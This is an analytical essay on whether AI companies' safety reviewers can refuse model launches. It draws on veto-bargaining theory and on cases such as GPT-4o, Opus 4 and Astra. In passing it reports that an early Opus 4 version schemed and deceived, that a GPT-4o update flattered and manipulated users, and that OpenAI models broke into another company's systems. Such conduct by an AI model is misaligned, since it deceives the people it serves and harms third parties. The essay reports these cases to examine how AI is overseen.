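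The stakes in drug licensing are closer to those in AI. When the US Food and Drug Administration declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the problems, which the company can fix before applying again. The refusal is a delay if the company eventually succeeds and a block if it gives up. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so much of the rejection happens before the regulator's final decision. AI companies drop few flagship models at the equivalent stage.

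The bigger difference is the evidence. A drug company has to show with clinical trials that its product works and that the benefits outweigh the risks, so the regulator sees estimates of B and H from real patients. Nobody can ethically run a trial in which real attackers use a model to build weapons. Unlike a disease, attackers also study safeguards to find ways around them, so a value of r that was accurate on launch day may be too high a month later.

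## Do safety teams lack the power to refuse a launch?

Safety teams have some power over launches, but there is little evidence that they could stop one their chief executive was determined to make. They have won new safeguards, narrower access and delays of a few weeks. In other cases, a company gave them only a week to test a flagship model, launched despite its testers' unease, or bypassed a review board.

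Reviewers have almost never blocked a launch, but that doesn't show whether they have the power to. A company that knows its reviewers can refuse will change the launch until they no longer want to, so even a strong veto may go unused.

### A launch worth 100

Suppose a launch is worth 100 to a company, in arbitrary units, and its reviewers insist on safeguards that would reduce that value to 60. If the reviewers can refuse the launch, the company adds the safeguards and launches, because 60 is better than the nothing it would get by cancelling.

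Now suppose the chief executive can overrule the reviewers, but doing so would lose the company 15, perhaps because some staff would resign and the press would find out. The company will offer safeguards that cost at most 15, since it won't spend 40 to avoid losing 15. Reviewers who expect the executive to overrule them have good reason to accept, because they might otherwise get nothing, so the company launches in this case too.

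| Cost of the safeguards reviewers want | If reviewers can truly refuse | If overruling them costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The company adds them all and keeps 90 | The company adds them all and keeps 90 |
| 40 | The company adds them all and keeps 60 | The company spends at most 15 and keeps at least 85 |
| 120 | The company cancels the launch | The company spends at most 15 and keeps at least 85 |

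A launch is blocked only when strong reviewers want safeguards that cost more than the launch is worth. Few safeguards on a flagship model cost that much, so even strong reviewers would rarely block its launch.

We can learn very little about a safety team's power from safeguards that are easy for the developer to add, because weak reviewers can get them as easily as strong ones. Strong reviewers are more likely to get what they want when it would place a heavy burden on the developer.

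A company risks more by overruling its reviewers if they are willing to resign, if it has to publish their advice, or if the public is already worried. It risks less if the reviewers fear for their jobs or if nobody outside the company would hear about the dispute.

### What the presidential veto teaches

Political scientists call this kind of situation veto bargaining. One side makes a proposal, and the other either accepts it or keeps things as they are. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews the theory, mostly as it applies to the US president and Congress.

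In the basic model, Congress knows exactly what the president will accept. It picks the bill it likes best among those he would sign, so he never vetoes anything, but his power to veto still changes the law. Cameron and McCarty conclude that nobody can infer the extent of veto power from how often a president uses it.

In the same model, the president also signs any bill that Congress could pass over his veto, because he would only be hurt by losing that fight. Safety reviewers at AI companies may behave the same way. Even if OpenAI's chief executive has never overruled the Safety Advisory Group, the group may have recommended only what it expected him to accept.

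Presidents vetoed 434 bills between 1945 and 1992, according to Cameron's *The Presidential Veto*. That was only about 2% of the bills Congress passed, but the share was up to 20% for very important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress. A veto requires both disagreement and some uncertainty, usually about what the president will accept.

Suppose the company in the launch example doesn't know whether its reviewers will insist on safeguards costing 40 or accept a weaker set costing 20. If they refuse the weaker set, the company loses 30 to the delay and then returns with the stronger set. Offering the stronger set at once leaves it with 60. Offering the weaker set leaves it with 80 if the reviewers accept and 30 if they refuse. The company should offer the weaker set if it thinks the chance of a refusal is below 40%.

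Reviewers with real power should therefore refuse now and then, when a company misjudges what they will accept. But AI executives work alongside their reviewers and can ask them what they want, so companies should misjudge this less often than Congress does. A refusal may also look like a delay from outside. Cameron found that a veto usually killed a minor bill, while Congress sometimes revised an important one and passed it again. An AI company would presumably revise a flagship model and resubmit it too.

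A veto gives less power if the other side controls the evidence. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) models a case in which neither side initially knows which proposals would suit the veto holder, and the proposer designs the test to find out. AI reviewers are in a similar position when company leaders decide how many days the reviewers get with a model. Even reviewers who are completely free to refuse a launch may not have time to find a good reason to.

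### Three signs of power

Since blocks are poor evidence of a safety team's power, it makes more sense to look at how much the company concedes, whether launch dates move, and whether the company changes its standards to fit the launch.

A large concession from executives is better evidence of a safety team's power than a small one, but they may want the safeguards for their own reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits or protecting the company's reputation. The best evidence is a concession they make even though they think it is unnecessary.

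Launch dates are useful evidence of reviewers' power because delays are expensive and hard to hide. If reviewers can impose a loss of only 15 on a company, for example, they can't win a delay that would lose it 30. Still, a launch can slip for ordinary technical reasons, and a company that never announces a date can move it without outsiders noticing.

A company can avoid overruling anyone by changing the standard. If its rules require demanding safeguards, it can rewrite them to require less demanding ones. Some rewrites fix real mistakes, so the timing matters. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune that it would be troubling if companies gave less priority to particular risks just as their systems were getting close to posing them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see the framework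 updated but criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models that someone has trained further).

### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and its investor Microsoft once had a joint safety board that reviewed models before release. Before GPT-4's public launch in March 2023, Microsoft tested the model on Bing search users in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, described what happened as "kind of completely ignored".

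Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It confirmed the model's use only after the *New Yorker* published its investigation, about three years later.

OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. In winter 2022, chief executive Sam Altman told them it had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors about the India test. Both claims come from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey.

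Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar problem in testimony in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting…* (2026). She was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, but she was under oath.

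The India test is the best evidence that a review board's approval could be optional in practice. A board with real power would have made Microsoft wait, or at least face consequences for going ahead, and there is no sign that it faced any. The test is weaker evidence about how OpenAI treats its reviewers today, because it was limited, it took place before OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework, and it was Microsoft that went ahead.

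### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply that framework. OpenAI's leaders set the launch date first, and testers had to fit their evaluations into one week. The company invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the *Washington Post* for a July 2024 report.

OpenAI disputed part of this account. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said a week was enough to complete them but admitted the timing was "squeezed" and not the best way to do it. Evaluators in several cities had been ready to start as soon as they got the model, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI also held back some multimedia features for more safety work and promised to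 allow more time in future.

The team also had a fallback plan. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This gave the testers some power, because a bad result would have changed which model customers got. But it would not have changed the launch date, and the Safety Advisory Group had been warned that it would have little time to study the results.

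Staff expected GPT-4o to pass, and nothing since suggests that it had the catastrophic abilities the tests were meant to detect, so the rush probably did little direct harm. It matters more as evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because the company treated the launch date as fixed only five months after publishing its new rules.

Two former employees thought this was part of a pattern. William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February 2024, said safety work was "rushed and not very solid" because the company wanted to meet its shipping date. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on the long-term risks of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both had decided to leave, so they may be more critical than most employees, but they also had less to lose by speaking.

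### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its most powerful models to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and one current tester called the new schedule "reckless". According to Storyboard18, the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also said that testing had fewer resources and was less thorough. OpenAI was then about to release its reasoning model o3.

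Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

Heidecke has a point. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, and a small improvement on a familiar model needs less study than GPT-4 did. But automation does much less to speed up tests that depend on people, such as trials of whether novices can plan an attack, or experts' attempts to find a new jailbreak. When automated scores are ambiguous, these tests often matter most.

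In a 2026 memo announcing Heidecke's departure, OpenAI research chief Mark Chen wrote that release cycles "have come down greatly" and that the company had bigger problems coordinating safety work than ever before, according to WIRED. Reports of shorter schedules therefore come from OpenAI's leadership as well as from unhappy testers.

### An update that felt "slightly off"

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

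OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company launched a model even though some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. OpenAI gave those results more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company also did not describe anyone demanding that it stop the launch. A reasonable manager could have made the same mistake. But the burden of proof was on the people with doubts, and a vague worry was not enough to delay the launch by even a few days so they could investigate.

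After this failure, OpenAI tightened its launch rules in the reviewers' favour. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgment and user trials looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. OpenAI gave up fairly little by making this change, since an update to an existing product is much easier to postpone than a new flagship.

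### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report

Google released its new flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025 but published no safety report on it for weeks. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the first version of the report, published in April, as light on details. Google had labelled the March release experimental, so the company may not have considered it a full launch, although the public could already use the model.

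Similarly, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that month without a safety report because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier, Fortune reported.

Publishing a safety report late makes reviewers easier to ignore. Executives have to consider how a launch will look if outsiders can read about the model's problems that day. They have less reason to if the report comes out weeks later, when most customers have already started using the model and journalists have moved on to the next one. A late report doesn't show that the company tested late or that its reviewers objected.

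### Why it is hard to say no

The chief executive's power to choose the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group affects their bargaining power as well as their loyalty. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) finds that a proposer who is unsure what the other side would veto may do best to offer it a wide range of options, and that the other side then often gets exactly what it wants. Reviewers can therefore benefit from being hard to predict, but an executive who chooses them and works with them all year will usually know the minimum they would accept.

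OpenAI's board should be a check on launches, and the chair of its safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays. The *New Yorker* found that Altman's allies had filled the board, according to a summary by Tech Brew, but that account may be too simple, since loyalists would have had little reason to request delays.

Anthropic's board should be more independent because its outside Trust appoints some of the directors, but the Trust was slow to use this power. It was due to appoint three of the five directors by November 2024, but *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in May 2025.

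Reviewers who own shares in their company also have a financial reason to avoid delaying a launch. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, and in August 2026 OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at $1 trillion, according to CTech. If a long delay lowered the company's value by 2%, a reviewer with $5 million in shares would lose $100,000, while most of the benefit of a safer launch would go to strangers.

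Shares also give staff a reason to fear an accident, which could hurt the company's value far more than a delay. But a reviewer can't lose more than the shares are worth, however many people an accident harms. There is no public evidence that any reviewer has approved a launch for this reason. The greater worry is that everyone involved in the decision, including the executives and most of the directors, has the same financial interest in going ahead.

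An early launch date makes it even harder to refuse a launch. By the time reviewers see the final model, the company may have booked advertising, promised the model to customers and announced a staff celebration, and each commitment adds to the pressure to launch. Reviewers who ask for another month then seem to be causing a problem, even if the schedule was never realistic.

OpenAI has also repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. It dissolved the Superalignment team, which Leike had co-led, in May 2024, the AGI Readiness team that October, and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to TNW. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson denied this and said that strong leaders for each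 area of risk now reported to the head of safety. The article noted that the *Financial Times* had described much the same arrangement.

A reorganisation can give reviewers more power. When OpenAI brought safety and research closer together in 2026, it promised safety staff a more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Reviewers who join a project early can correct a problem before it becomes difficult to fix. But they become partly responsible for the product, and may find it harder to tell colleagues that months of shared work should not ship.

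### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers agree on little else. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

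Balesni believed that OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored and, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. These accounts come from an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

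Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company has good reason to protect some information, especially about how its most dangerous models work, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had also fired two researchers for alleged leaking in 2024, one from a safety team and one who had spent time on such a team.

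The firings could weaken reviewers even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Overruling reviewers is risky partly because they might tell someone, such as the board, an outside evaluator or the press. If staff don't know what they are allowed to disclose, they will probably disclose much less than they could. In their letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

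OpenAI could reduce this effect, without revealing the information itself, by explaining which rule the researchers broke and what staff may tell an outside evaluator. Instead, the company stressed in its statement that it needed "a high degree of trust", which gives a nervous employee little guidance.

In the Associated Press report, neither side connected the firings to a particular launch. The firings are evidence about the conditions reviewers work under, and only indirect evidence about whether anyone can refuse a launch.

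### Opus 4, Mythos and Astra

The three main cases give mixed results on concessions, dates and standards.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Mythos and Fable | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | Moderate computing costs and few blocked requests | Two months without a general release, then very broad classifiers | Heavy monitoring, with the strongest hacking functions for vetted users only |
| Launch date | No known delay | No public date to move | A few weeks late, partly because of the break-in |
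| Standards | Anthropic narrowed a security rule eight days before launch | No threshold for hacking, and Anthropic had just dropped its promise to pause | OpenAI published its release requirement along with its finding that Astra met it |

For Claude Opus 4, the evidence mostly suggests that the reviewers were weak, or at least doesn't show that they were strong. The ASL-3 safeguards were a real improvement, but they were a small burden for Anthropic, so they resemble the safeguards costing 10 in the example. The change to the security rule is more worrying, because Anthropic may have changed the standard when it could have delayed the launch.

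One part of the Opus 4 review looks better, because customers never got the version that a reviewer opposed. Apollo Research, the outside group that later tested Astra, examined an early version of the model and advised Anthropic against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. In its system card, Anthropic attributed much of this behavior to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which later training reduced.

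But the refusal was only a small setback for Anthropic, since it was still training the model. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* also found it strange that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final version. Apollo therefore had no chance to judge whether Anthropic had fixed the problem it had objected to.

Anthropic made a much larger concession with Mythos, keeping its best model from most paying customers for two months. But its leaders chose to do this without a rule that required it, so it is hard to tell whether the reviewers could have held the model back over the chief executive's objection.

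The standards also provide little evidence on whether safety teams can refuse a launch. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month that its staff first got access to Mythos Preview. The timing looks bad, but reviewers could not have invoked the old policy over a model's hacking ability.

When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June, it used a power that no internal reviewer is known to have. To get its product back, Anthropic made concessions over a weakness it considered minor. No AI company's own safety team is publicly known to have won a concession like that against its leaders' wishes.

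Such cases may exist without being publicly known, since a company would have little reason to publicise them. An executive who gives in to the safety team will probably describe the result as a shared decision. But after seven years of launches, and with many former employees willing to talk, it is a little surprising that no clear example has come out.

Astra is the best evidence that safety teams have real influence. OpenAI delayed a flagship, spent heavily on monitoring and withheld functions that security companies would have paid for. It also accepted a higher risk rating when it might have been able to defend a lower one. The delay, monitoring and restrictions were all expensive, and weak reviewers would have struggled to get them in an ordinary month.

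August 2026 was unusual, however, because OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic had disclosed breaches of its own on 30 July and stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A chief executive who overruled the safety team then would have risked resignations, headlines and government action. In the example's terms, the penalty for overruling the reviewers may have jumped from 15 to well over 40. The reviewers' formal powers had not changed, so their influence could shrink again once the public loses interest.

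The way OpenAI applied its standards is less encouraging. On 25 July, two weeks before it announced that Astra might be Critical, outside experts were arguing that the models behind the break-in might have reached that level, which would have required OpenAI to pause their development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). One of those models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated as High and continued to sell.

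The experts may have been wrong about Sol. It later did much worse than Astra on difficult hacking tests, and it had help from a more capable prototype during the break-in. But an accident of that size was a good reason to reconsider the rating in public, and OpenAI did not apply the rule that would have caused it the most trouble.

Astra's four-week delay is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not published the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Everything the company has made public is consistent with the group having asked for four weeks or for three months. If it asked for four weeks, it may have real power, or it may have asked only for what it thought it could get. If it asked for three months, the chief executive overruled it on the most dangerous model the company had ever released.
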